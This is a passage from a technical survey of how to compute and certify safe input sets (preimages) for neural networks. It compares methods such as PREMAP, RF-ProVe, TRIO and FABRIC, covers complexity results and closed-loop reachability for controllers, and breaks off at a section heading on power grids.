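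Zhang and colleagues got an inner approximation from INVPROP by running it on the violations, so that everything outside the resulting set is safe. On the parking task, this safe set covered 91% of the preimage in 2.4 seconds, close to PREMAP's 94.5%. On one version of the aircraft task, it covered 44% in six minutes, while PREMAP covered 77% in 13 seconds. INVPROP's safe set is also awkward to use because it is what remains after removing a union of polytopes.

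Inner and outer approximations are useful together when it matters both which inputs are certain to be in the preimage and which are certain to be outside it. Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP on a classifier with an extra output for inputs unlike its training data. Their outer approximation certified which inputs the network would always reject as outliers. PREMAP2 later added an inner approximation that certified 90% of the inputs the network would always accept, in 6.9 seconds without a graphics processor.

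### Boxes tested by sampling

Marzari and colleagues argue that sound methods will always have trouble with large networks, because computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. They propose a looser problem in which the user chooses a coverage c, an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned regions should contain at least a share c of the preimage, and points outside the preimage should take up at most a share ε of the regions' volume.

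Their method, RF-ProVe, works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs and run the network to label each one safe or unsafe.
2. Train many decision trees on these labels. Each tree cuts the domain into boxes by repeatedly splitting one input's range.
3. Keep the boxes that contain only safe samples.
4. Draw n new inputs in each of these boxes and discard the box if any of them is a violation.
5. Stop when the remaining boxes reach the desired coverage, estimated from fresh samples.

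The number of new inputs is n = ln δ / ln R, rounded up, where R is the share of the box that should be safe and 1 − δ is the confidence. If the true share is below R, the chance that all n inputs are safe is less than Rⁿ, which is at most δ. For 99% safe volume and 99% confidence, n is 459. The method's main advantage is that n doesn't depend on the network's size or input dimension.

A box that passes a sampling test can still contain violations. In the small network, violations fill about 0.2% of the square [0.45, 2]², in its lower-left corner. The square would pass a test with 459 samples 38% of the time. This error may be acceptable for inputs that arrive at random, but an attacker could search for the corner.

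The confidence also applies to only one box at a time. To be 99% confident in a thousand boxes together, a simple correction raises n from 459 to 1,146. More seriously, the published algorithm skips step 4 for any box that already contains n training samples. The tree drew the box around those samples because they were safe, so they are not an independent test and the formula doesn't strictly apply. Always drawing new samples would fix this with little extra computation.

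ε-ProVe, an earlier method from the same line of work, estimates the range of outputs in a region from samples and keeps splitting the region until the estimate meets the requirement. Marzari and colleagues say that it prioritizes coverage and often returns very many small boxes, sometimes running out of memory. They report that RF-ProVe needs fewer regions than existing methods and can handle cases that are difficult for provable ones.

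### Networks built to have exact preimages

All of these methods take the network as given. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, train a different kind of network, called TRIO, whose preimages are easy to write down. Its output is

F(x) = min over r of [βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x))],

where dᵣ(x) is a distance from a learned centre, which can count some directions more than others. The function φᵣ starts at zero and always increases, and it can itself be a neural network.

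Suppose the output must not exceed a limit g. The minimum is at most g exactly when at least one of its terms is. Because φᵣ always increases, a term is at most g exactly when x lies within a certain distance of that term's centre. The preimage is therefore a union of ellipsoids, with at most one for each term. For example, F(x) = min((x + 2)², (x − 2)²) is at most 1 on the intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. If the limit rises to 9, they grow to [−5, 1] and [−1, 5] and merge. If the limit changes after training, only the radii need recalculating.

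In the simplest version, the ellipsoids are ℓ₂ balls, so a finite collection of balls covers the whole preimage. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that even this version can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired. Their guaranteed error is proportional to Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of terms and d is the number of inputs. Halving this error takes about 8 times as many terms with three inputs and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

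In a comparison on a two-input test function whose preimages come in several pieces, TRIO gave its preimage in 0.01 seconds, while PREMAP2 took 228 seconds to cover 80% of the preimage of an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. PREMAP2 is designed for problems with many inputs, so this was not its best setting, but the difference in speed is still very large.

TRIO's preimage is exact for the trained network, which may differ from the function it imitates. On a series of increasingly irregular functions, the overlap between TRIO's preimage and the function's true preimage fell from 99% to 84%. TRIO still did better than ordinary networks on the hardest functions. Its main limitation is that it can't describe the preimage of an already trained network. Its theorem also covers only a limit on a single output.

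### The reply in favour of balls

Supporters of balls can answer that high coverage is of little use if nobody can work with the description. In the digit test with radius 0.09, PREMAP returned 563 pieces. Each piece needs nine inequalities, one per wrong digit, and each inequality has 784 coefficients and a constant. The full description takes about 4 million numbers, not counting the splits, while the network has about 130,000 parameters. A ball needs 785 numbers. Marzari and colleagues choose boxes over general polytopes for a similar reason, since they consider unions of half-spaces harder to compute and often harder to interpret.

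Running the network is a faster way to check whether a single input is safe than searching through the pieces of a preimage description. The description is useful for questions about many inputs at once, such as how far an input can move before it becomes unsafe.

A polytope gives each input inside it a tolerance, which is the distance to the nearest face. But many faces only separate two safe pieces, so this distance can be smaller than the true tolerance. In the exact description of the small network, the input (0.1, 1.5) is 0.1 from the cut at x₁ = 0, so its piece guarantees an ℓ∞ tolerance of only 0.1, although the true tolerance is 0.5. The first, coarser polytope, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, guaranteed 0.3. Splitting raised the coverage from 60% to 100% but reduced the guaranteed tolerance for this input to a third.

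Polytopes and balls can also work together, because finding the largest ball inside a polytope is easy. If the polytope's faces are given by inequalities a·x + b ≥ 0, we look for the centre c and the largest r with

a·c + b ≥ r‖a‖\*

for every face. This is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with thousands of inputs. For the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 in the small network's domain, it returns the centre (1.25, 1.25) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.75. This is the best square in the whole preimage, which LEVIS-α only approaches. The result depends on a good linear bound, though. When the bound is loose, the polytope is too small and so is the ball, and solving the nearest-violation problem from the same centre would give a larger radius.

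## How much of a preimage balls can cover, and at what cost

The largest square inside the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 covers only half of the triangle's area. In two dimensions, a ball and the triangle's slanted edge each take three numbers to describe, but the triangle covers far more of the small network's preimage than any single ball.

| Shape | Area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball at (1, 1) | 1 | 13% |
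| ℓ₂ ball at (1, 1) | 1.57 | 21% |
| ℓ₁ ball at (1, 1) | 2 | 27% |
| Best-placed ℓ∞ ball, at (1.25, 1.25) | 2.25 | 30% |
| Best-placed ℓ₂ ball, at about (1.12, 1.12) | 2.43 | 32% |
| Triangle x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 4.5 | 60% |

The point (1, 1) is already the best centre for an ℓ₁ ball, so one such ball can cover at most 27% of the preimage. With the best centres, single balls in the three norms cover similar fractions, all less than a third.

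Adding two unit squares in each arm of the L-shape to the best single square raises coverage to 83%. These five squares cover more of the preimage than one triangle does, and more than the two polytopes that PREMAP would get from its first split, which cover 80%. Balls are therefore a reasonable choice with two inputs.

### What more inputs do to a ball

An ℓ₂ ball fills 79% of its enclosing cube in two dimensions, 52% in three, and only 0.25% in ten. If the preimage of a ten-input network is a cube, no ℓ₂ ball inside it can cover more than 0.25% of it, so covering half takes at least 201 balls. An ℓ₁ ball fills even less of its enclosing cube. With d inputs the fraction is 1/d!, which is 17% in three dimensions and about one part in 3.6 million in ten.

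This comparison favours cubes on the assumption that all three balls have the same radius, which is true when the nearest boundary limits a single input. When the boundary limits the total of all the inputs, the ℓ₂ radius is √d times the ℓ∞ radius and the ℓ₁ radius is d times the ℓ∞ radius, which reverses the order of the volumes. The table gives each ball's volume as a multiple of the cube's.

| Nearest boundary limits | Inputs | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₁ |
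|---|---|---|---|---|
| one input | 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| one input | 10 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0000003 |
| the total | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| the total | 10 | 1 | 249 | 2,756 |

With ten inputs, a poor choice of norm can reduce the volume a ball covers by a factor of thousands or millions, and the right choice depends on the boundary's orientation.

Volume is not a useful measure for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so raising a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 2,400. If each pixel runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains at most one part in 10⁵⁴⁸ of the input domain. PREMAP could reach about 75% coverage for digits only because Zhang and colleagues used a small ball around one image as the whole domain.

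### Small balls along the boundary

After a few large balls fill the middle of a preimage, much of what remains is a thin layer along the boundary. A new ball centred in a layer of thickness h has a radius of at most h.

Even a flat boundary causes this. Suppose two touching discs of radius 1 rest on a straight wall. The largest disc that fits in the gap between them and the wall has radius 1/4. A disc of radius 1/9 fits between that disc and one of the large ones, then a disc of radius 1/16, and so on.

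Squares leave gaps only along slanted boundaries, because they can lie flush against boundaries parallel to an axis. After the five squares above, two right-angled triangles with short sides of length 0.5 remain uncovered along the small network's slanted edge. The largest square that fits in such a triangle has side 0.25. It fills half the triangle and leaves two triangles half as wide. Each further round halves the uncovered area along the edge and needs twice as many new squares as the last. After ten rounds we have added 2,046 squares, the smallest with sides of about 0.0005, and gaps still remain. A polytope can represent the same edge exactly with one inequality.

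With d inputs, halving the thickness of the uncovered layer takes roughly 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many cubes. That is about 4 times as many with three inputs and 512 times as many with ten.

Filling the interior can also take many balls. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it. For a cube with sides of length 1 and ℓ∞ balls of width 0.1, the covering number is 10 with one input, 1,000 with three and 10 billion with ten. An inner approximation that fills the cube with balls this size needs at least as many, since its balls must also stay inside the cube. Larger balls reduce the number needed where they fit, but they don't fit anywhere in a preimage that is narrow in even one direction.

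The 52 balls that LEVIS-β found on the nine-bus power network fit this pattern. The largest has a radius of 23.58 MW and the median radius is 0.42 MW, so it would take about 177,000 balls of the median radius to match the largest one's volume. The 26 smallest balls together add at most 0.015% of that volume, although the solver had to find a nearest violation for each one.

### Volumes on the nine-bus network

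Chehade and colleagues report radii but no volumes for the three balls around the usual demands on the nine-bus network. The volumes below come from the formulas for a cube, a sphere and an octahedron, and are in cubic megawatts because each of the three inputs is in megawatts.

| Norm | Radius | Volume | Compared with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 16.24 MW | 34,300 | 1 |
| ℓ₂ | 28.12 MW | 93,100 | 2.7 |
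| ℓ₁ | 47.28 MW | 140,900 | 4.1 |

The octahedron is the largest by a wide margin. But in an earlier version of the paper, Chehade and colleagues write that the ℓ∞ ball has the largest radius and the ℓ₁ ball the smallest. That can't be true of any network when the balls share a centre, because a vector's ℓ₁ length is at least its ℓ₂ length, which is at least its ℓ∞ length. Their own radii follow this order. If they meant volume, the claim could be true, but it doesn't fit these figures. The accompanying drawing may show a different trained network, perhaps one whose nearest violation depends mostly on a single demand.

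The ℓ₂ radius suggested that the nearest violation involves all three demands, and the ℓ₁ radius gives more information about the boundary. For a flat boundary that depends only on the total of three inputs, the distance formula gives ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ radii in the ratio 1 : √3 : 3, or 1 : 1.73 : 3. The reported radii have the ratio 1 : 1.73 : 2.91. A single flat boundary would produce these numbers if the three demands had weights of about 34%, 33% and 33%. The radii don't depend on the signs of the weights, so a boundary on two demands minus the third would give the same ratio. Total demand is the more natural interpretation, since the generators together have to supply all three demands.

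On this reading, the network begins to violate the limits when total demand differs from its usual 315 MW by about 47 to 49 MW. A cube fits such a boundary poorly because one of its corners touches it while most of the cube's surface is still far away.

A cube also gives a separate range for each demand, so an operator can check the three readings one at a time without adding anything up. Cubes can be easier to compute than ℓ₂ balls, too. According to Jordan and colleagues, finding the distance to a flat piece of boundary takes a linear program in the ℓ∞ norm and a quadratic program in the ℓ₂ norm, and the mixed-integer approach works for ℓ₂ only if the solver can handle quadratic programs. The ℓ₁ norm also leads to linear programs, so cubes don't have this advantage over ℓ₁ balls.

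### Coverage on controllers with more inputs

Boxes give some idea of how cubes would do on larger problems, because a cube is a box with equal sides. Marzari and colleagues compared PREMAP with the sampling methods RF-ProVe and ε-ProVe. They set a coverage target of 75% for the first two tasks below and 90% for the third.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, 4 inputs | 66 pieces, 75.5%, 32 s | 72 pieces, 76.5%, 2 s | 22 pieces, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
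| Landing a spacecraft, 8 inputs | 97 pieces, 75.1%, 85 s | 440 pieces, 76.5%, 12 s | 42 pieces, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft, 8 inputs | 1,002 pieces, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929 pieces, 85.0%, 260 s | 136 pieces, 90.1%, 66 s |

On the hardest task, RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the target. Violations make up about 0.3% of its boxes' volume, whereas PREMAP's pieces contain none. Without the retest on fresh samples, the share of violations on the two eight-input tasks rose to about 3.5%.

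So 136 boxes can describe most of an eight-input preimage, if we accept a small error. We would probably need far more cubes. If four of a box's eight sides are ten times as long as the other four, filling it takes 10,000 cubes.

### What the hardness results rule out

Some of the computation is due to the problem itself rather than the choice of shape. Everett noted that deciding whether a single region contains a violation is NP-complete. Given the right hint, one can quickly confirm that a violation exists, but a method that decided every case quickly would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution.

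*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs gaps in the original 2017 proof. Its hint lists which ReLUs are active, which reduces the search for a violation to a linear program. The earlier proof used the violating input itself as the hint, without showing that this input can be written in a reasonable number of digits.

For the other half of the proof, they build a network out of a logical formula. Take the clause "A or B or not C" and let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

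1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 0 when A and B are false and C is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up one such term per clause, and a few more units force the inputs to be exactly 0 or 1. With m clauses, the sum reaches m only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. If we call such inputs violations, proving the region safe means proving that the formula has no solution. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays this hard with one hidden layer and one output.

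A method that finds exact safe balls therefore has to solve a problem that is NP-hard in the worst case for each ball. Fixed-region verification has the same worst-case difficulty, but current verifiers still decide most of the competition's checks within minutes, so NP-completeness alone is not a reason to abandon either approach.

Measuring the whole safe set is harder. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove that counting a network's violations is #P-complete. Their proof matches each solution of a logical formula with exactly one violation. They restrict the inputs to a finite grid so that violations can be counted, and they consider this harmless because computers store numbers with limited precision.

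They also give an exact method that calls an ordinary verifier repeatedly. It checks each region for violations and for safe inputs. If a region contains both, the method halves it and checks each half. On a toy network with a grid of 10,201 inputs, this gives 8,951 violations, or 87.7%.

Exact counting quickly becomes impractical. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues), it took 234 minutes to find that 79.1% of the domain was safe for a network with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to return 335 boxes that filled 78.5% of the domain, though with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

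Covering only part of the preimage is still hard. The same paper points out that no deterministic method can run in polynomial time and always get within a constant factor of the safe count, unless P = NP. A method guaranteed to find at least 1% of the safe inputs in every network would have to return something whenever a safe input existed, so it would also decide whether any given formula has a solution. Starting from a known safe input, as LEVIS does, doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of the preimage may lie in a separate piece.

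Guarantees of coverage therefore need an assumption about the preimage's shape. ε-ProVe's guarantee assumes that the safe set divides into boxes at least k times as wide as the finest cut the method makes. The method then covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the safe set with high probability, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, this lower bound is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Actual coverage can be much higher, as the eight-input results above show, but the higher figure can't be guaranteed in advance.

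Having few inputs helps by limiting the number of linear pieces, but only up to a point. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of at most n ReLUs has at most on the order of nᵈ pieces. For 50 ReLUs, that is 125,000 with three inputs and about 10¹⁷ with ten. Each extra hidden layer of this size adds another d to the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve. Even with a single input, deciding whether a deep network's output is ever positive is NP-hard.

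This applies to the claim that LEVIS-β captures the entire verifiable space. On some networks, any method that did so would take impractically long. High coverage may well be achievable on a small network with three inputs, and the hardness results don't rule that out.

### When one ball is enough

One argument for balls is that most users don't need the whole preimage. Someone who runs a system near a known operating point has only a small domain to cover. On the nine-bus network, the exact ℓ∞ ball covers the whole range of demands used in training, while the ℓ∞ ball from the Lipschitz bound covers 8% of it.

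This answers the complaint about coverage well, but it helps fixed-region verification at least as much. An engineer who knows the range of demands can give it to a verifier as a box and get the same assurance from one check, without finding the nearest violation.

The ball is more useful when the range might change. Suppose the first demand starts to vary by 20 MW while the other two vary by only 2 MW. The old check no longer applies, and the cube is too narrow. But the engineer can add the three changes, which total at most 24 MW, and see that the octahedron of radius 47.28 contains the entire new range.

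## Control: which starting states are safe

In the power-grid example, the demands come from outside the network, so an engineer can state their range in advance. But a controller's inputs depend partly on its own earlier outputs. The network takes the state of a system, such as a car's position and speed, as input and computes an action. That action affects the system's next state, which becomes the next input.

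A system with a single position x is enough to show what this changes. Let the network be u(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x and so pushes the position back towards zero. The next position is

x′ = x + ½u(x) = ½x.

The actions between −1 and 1 have the preimage [−1, 1] under the network. But the next position lies between −1 and 1 from every start in [−2, 2], and the position after k steps does so from every start in [−2ᵏ, 2ᵏ]. The set of safe starting states is therefore a preimage of the network and the system's motion together, repeated for as long as the system runs, rather than of the network alone.

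### Following a starting set forward

Forward reachability applies fixed-region verification to this loop. An engineer chooses a set of starting states. A tool encloses the network's actions over that set, then encloses the states that can follow and uses this second enclosure as the input set for the next step. If no enclosure touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for the whole period. If some enclosure lies entirely inside the goal set, the system reaches the goal from every starting state in the chosen set.

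Both conclusions are sound, but any excess in one enclosure carries over into the next. Suppose a tool bounds the position and the action separately. For x in [−1, 1], the action also lies in [−1, 1], so x + ½u(x) appears to range from −1.5 to 1.5. The bound at −1.5 combines the position −1 with the action −1, although the network's action there is +1. After ten steps, the enclosure extends from about −58 to 58, while the true positions are all within 0.001 of zero. Linear bounds can avoid this error.

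The shape of the enclosure also causes growth. If a system with two state variables rotates every state by 45° at each step, a square of starting states returns to its original position after eight steps. An upright box around a square rotated by 45° has sides √2 times as long as the square's, so a tool that draws a new box at every step ends with sides 16 times too long. Tools reduce this growth by using shapes that can rotate with the system, splitting the starting set, or putting several steps into one optimisation problem.

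### What forward tools could prove in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for systems of this kind. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. In most of the benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and the system holds each action until the next reading. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

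The table covers three of the tools. A time on its own means that the tool proved the property from the full starting set.

| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance behind a car | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a car to a goal | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Keeping a cart on a spring within limits | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
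| Turning a rigid body without entering an unsafe set | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller start only |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | smaller start only |
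| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | smaller start only | undecided | no result |

All three tools also found that a simple airplane model violates its limits, each in under seven seconds.

The undecided cases are consistent with enclosures growing over time. The pole's controller acts 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, while the car's controller acts only 50 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures looser. In the docking task, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues also blame the undecided result on the task's nonlinear safety condition, which allows a higher speed when the spacecraft are farther apart.

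Many of the starting sets are very small. For the car, each coordinate of the starting position varies by 0.05, and the angle and speed by 0.01 each. When a tool failed, its developers sometimes shrank the set further. CORA's proof for the pole cuts the range of every variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach's proof for the quadrotor narrows six variables from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves one part in 10¹² of the volume. CROWN-Reach, which extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops, kept the full set for the quadrotor but split it into 1,024 pieces, which is why it took almost an hour.

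CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces when the robot's network was trained on single points, as usual, but only 25 when the network was trained on sets of inputs.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously, so it checks a slightly different system. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the angle stays in the required range from half a second after the start. With continuous actions, immrax found a starting state from which the angle violates this requirement. Whether a starting state is safe therefore depends on how often the network acts, as well as on the network itself.

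One benchmark partly addresses which starting states are safe by testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system from four rates of descent. If the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second are safe, but descents of 25.5 and 28.5 lead to a near collision. If the pilot always picks the worst acceleration, only 19.5 is safe. The limit for the middle choice therefore seems to lie between 22.5 and 25.5, and an engineer using this method would have to keep testing values to find it.

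### States that must reach a target and states that may

Backward reachability starts from the target and looks for the states that lead to it. If the system has disturbances, the same start can lead to different places. Suppose a gust can move the position in the example by up to 0.1 either way, so that

x′ = ½x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1,

and let the target be [−0.5, 0.5]. From x = 1, the next position lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the system may or may not land in the target. The states that must land there whatever the gust form the interval [−0.8, 0.8]. Those that may land there form [−1.2, 1.2].

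If the target is a goal, the engineer needs the must set, or an inner approximation of it, because the system has to arrive whatever the gusts. If the target is a set of unsafe states, the engineer needs the may set, or an outer approximation of it, because one bad gust is enough for an accident. Kotha and colleagues' example of an object near an obstacle is a case of the second kind.

### FABRIC: shrinking an outer box until it fits

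In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute both kinds of set for systems with ReLU controllers and nonlinear motion. They begin with an outer box. For each state variable, a solver finds the smallest and largest values from which the next state could lie in the target. It uses the mixed-integer encoding for the network and a polyhedral enclosure for the motion.

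The first box is loose because the enclosure must hold over the whole operating domain. The procedure uses this box as the new domain and repeats the calculation until the volume hardly changes. On a six-variable model of an aircraft's orientation, this refinement reduced the outer box's volume from 25,700 to 125 and increased the running time from 78 to 1,166 seconds. HyBReach-MILP, an earlier method, took 1,872 seconds to produce a box with a volume of 373,000. It often ran out of time, which loosened its bounds.

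(An outer box of this kind covers only states inside the operating domain. For their car benchmark, the printed domain limits the speed to 1, but the printed starting speed is about 1.5, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

SHARP, the simplest of the three inner methods, shrinks the outer box, which has centre c and half-widths rᵢ. Each candidate is a box with the same centre and half-widths ρᵢrᵢ, where every ρᵢ is between 0 and 1. A forward tool encloses the states that can follow from the candidate. If this enclosure fits inside the target, the candidate lies in the must set. SHARP uses a method similar to bisection to search for the factors ρᵢ that give the largest volume among candidates that pass this test.

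In the one-position example, the outer box is [−1.2, 1.2]. Scaling it by ⅔ gives [−0.8, 0.8], which is exactly the must set. A forward tool that bounds position and action separately would prove only [−0.27, 0.27], because it would overestimate the set of states that larger boxes lead to. The size of the inner set therefore depends on how tight the forward enclosure is.

An earlier short version, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), shrinks all the half-widths by one common factor ρ. This gives an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ if we measure distance as the largest |xᵢ − cᵢ|/rᵢ. Separate factors still give a weighted ℓ∞ ball, but the search also chooses the weights. This suits control systems, whose state variables often mix positions, angles and speeds.

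SHARP's main weakness is that its box must be centred on the centre of the outer box. If that point doesn't lead to the target, no box around it will work. The second method, CRISP, can move the centre. It samples points in the outer box, keeps those that lead to the target, and takes the largest box it can find inside their convex hull. A forward check must then prove that every point in this box leads to the target. If the check fails, the search continues inside that box. A third method, CLEAN, looks for a large box that contains none of the failed samples, so it suits must sets with holes.

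Akinwande and colleagues report the volumes of boxes of starting states from which the system is guaranteed to be in the goal set five steps later. Volumes in four and six dimensions are hard to picture, so the table gives the side length of a cube with the same volume. The results are for the smallest network on each task.

| System | State variables | Goal set | SHARP | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
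| Cart on a spring | 4 | 0.63 | 0.07 in 7 s | 0.14 in 9 s |
| Car | 4 | 1 | 0.28 in 158 s | 0.37 in 137 s |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 1 | 0.23 in 5.0 h | 0.30 in 1.5 h |

The inner boxes are narrower than the goal sets. Their coverage is unknown because nobody has measured the true must sets, which may also be narrow. BURNS, the only earlier tool for the same task, found a box with 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's on the cart, though without a separate forward proof. BURNS found no usable box for the car or the aircraft.

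### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC combines the two directions by running F steps forward from a fixed starting set and B steps backward from a target. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the forward enclosure after F steps must fit inside the inner approximation of the must set. To prove that it avoids the unsafe states, the forward enclosures must not intersect the unsafe set at any step up to F, and the last enclosure must also not intersect the outer approximations of the may sets for any of the remaining steps.

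Backward steps usually take more computation than forward steps, so Akinwande and colleagues use few of them. For the car, only 3 of the 50 steps run backward. With the largest network, a single all-forward run checked both properties in 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for the unsafe set, so it was 3.7 times faster in total. Replacing three steps probably saved this much time because the last forward steps were by far the slowest.

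The combination didn't always help. FABRIC took about twice as long as the forward method to check both properties on the aircraft model, and about eight times as long on the cart. Some of this extra time seems avoidable, because both checks start with the same forward steps and could share them.

The speed-up is also relative to one forward method. Sasaki and colleagues' car has the same starting set, time step and number of steps as FABRIC's, and their tools took 7 to 11 seconds to prove that it reaches its goal. The goals, networks and computers differ, so the times aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough that FABRIC's results don't show that backward analysis is worthwhile when the starting set is known.

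### Other shapes, at a larger scale

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) describes backward reachable sets with unions of more flexible pieces. Its networks use Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU because a Bernstein polynomial's coefficients directly bound its values. Each piece contains the inputs that keep every neuron's argument within a given range and also satisfy a set of linear inequalities. One run produces both an inner and an outer approximation. On image classifiers, the average coverage of the inner set ranged from 2% to 85%, depending on the network and the size of the input box.

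Another experiment used a closed loop, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah with 17 state variables, and replaced its motion with a linear approximation along a recorded run. Each time step then becomes two layers of a network, so 20 steps, or one second, become a 40-layer network. The target is a fall, so the inner set contains states that are certain to lead to a fall. This set is useful for warnings, but the safe states are those outside the outer set.

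The method handles almost three times as many state variables as the aircraft model has, but its guarantee is weaker than FABRIC's, whose enclosures account for the difference between the true motion and its approximation. Albool and Shoukry prove results only for the linear model and acknowledge that the simulator may behave differently, for example when the robot's contact with the ground changes.

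### Sets that a system never leaves

A proof that a system stays safe for 20 steps does not cover step 21. Invariant sets remove this limit. A set is invariant if every state in it leads in one step to a state in the same set, whatever the disturbance. If the set also contains no unsafe states, a system that starts in it stays safe forever, and checking a single step is enough to prove this.

In the one-position example with gusts, [−r, r] is invariant if ½r + 0.1 ≤ r, that is, if r ≥ 0.2. The interval [−1, 1] is therefore invariant, and one step leads from it into [−0.6, 0.6]. One step from [−0.1, 0.1] can lead anywhere in [−0.15, 0.15], so that interval isn't invariant. If every position between −1 and 1 is acceptable, [−0.1, 0.1] is still a safe ball for one step, but the proof no longer applies once the system leaves it. A safe ball ensures lasting safety only if it also leads back into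 itself or into another proved set.

A region of attraction is an invariant set of starting states from which the system stays safe and settles into a smaller invariant set inside it. In the example, if positions between −3 and 3 are safe, the system settles into [−0.2, 0.2] from every one of them. For systems with more complicated motion, *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) trains a network to estimate which states belong to such a region, then uses a verifier to certify the estimate. The network is part of the proof and doesn't control anything.

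Some methods that look similar check whether a suitable action exists. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) divides the state space into boxes that are proved to be inside the invariant set, proved to be outside it, or left undecided. A box passes the test if a single action sends every state in it back into the set. The neural network is part of the model of how the system moves, and the action can be chosen freely.

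*Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, by Zhang, Winn and colleagues, gives an example of a car whose trained controller misses its target after ten steps from a certain start. With small corrections added, the car reaches the target from the same start. That start is therefore in the paper's backward set, which allows corrections, but not in the must set of the controller alone.

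### Choosing a direction

If engineers know where a system will start, forward analysis can check directly whether those states are safe, and for many of the competition's tasks this takes seconds. Engineers need the safe set itself when they don't know the starting states in advance, for example when an operator has to decide whether to hand control to a network, or a monitor has to determine when to switch to a backup.

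It is also needed when a forward proof fails and we want to know which part of the starting set can still be proved safe. CORA's developers answered this for the pole by cutting every range to 40% of its original size. In effect, they tested one of SHARP's candidates by hand, with ρ = 0.4 and the starting set in place of the outer box.

The outer box from a backward calculation may contain states that do not reach the target, so it only narrows the search. The proof still comes from a forward calculation, which certifies the result if its enclosure fits inside the target.

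### Safe balls in a closed loop

Chehade and colleagues leave the use of LEVIS in closed loops to future work. The natural extension would include the motion and the disturbance in the nearest-violation problem. The solver would then search for the state closest to the ball's centre that some disturbance can take outside the target. In the one-position example with gusts, the closest such states to 0 lie just beyond ±0.8, so the ball centred at 0 is the whole must set.

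If the motion is linear, several steps still form one ReLU network and the exact encoding applies, but k steps can need up to k times as many yes-or-no variables as one step. If the motion is nonlinear, the solver must use an enclosure, which can include violations that never occur. The nearest violation in the enclosure is at most as far away as the nearest real one, so the radius may be smaller than necessary but not too large. This holds only if the solver proves that it has found the minimum distance, which LEVIS's faster method doesn't do.

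For a fixed centre, solving one such problem could replace SHARP's many forward checks. But it might take longer than all of them together, because SHARP can use any sound forward tool, including those that finish in seconds.

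## Power grids and medical devices: where the input range comes from

A power grid operator usually knows more about the inputs than a controller's designer knows about its starting states. Forecasts give a range for demand, and every generator has a minimum and maximum output, so researchers who verify neural networks for power grids tend to start from a fixed input range. In medicine, clinical limits define where a patient's blood glucose should stay, but these limits apply to the outcome of treatment, and the range of possible inputs is harder to specify.

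### Networks that replace a power-flow solver

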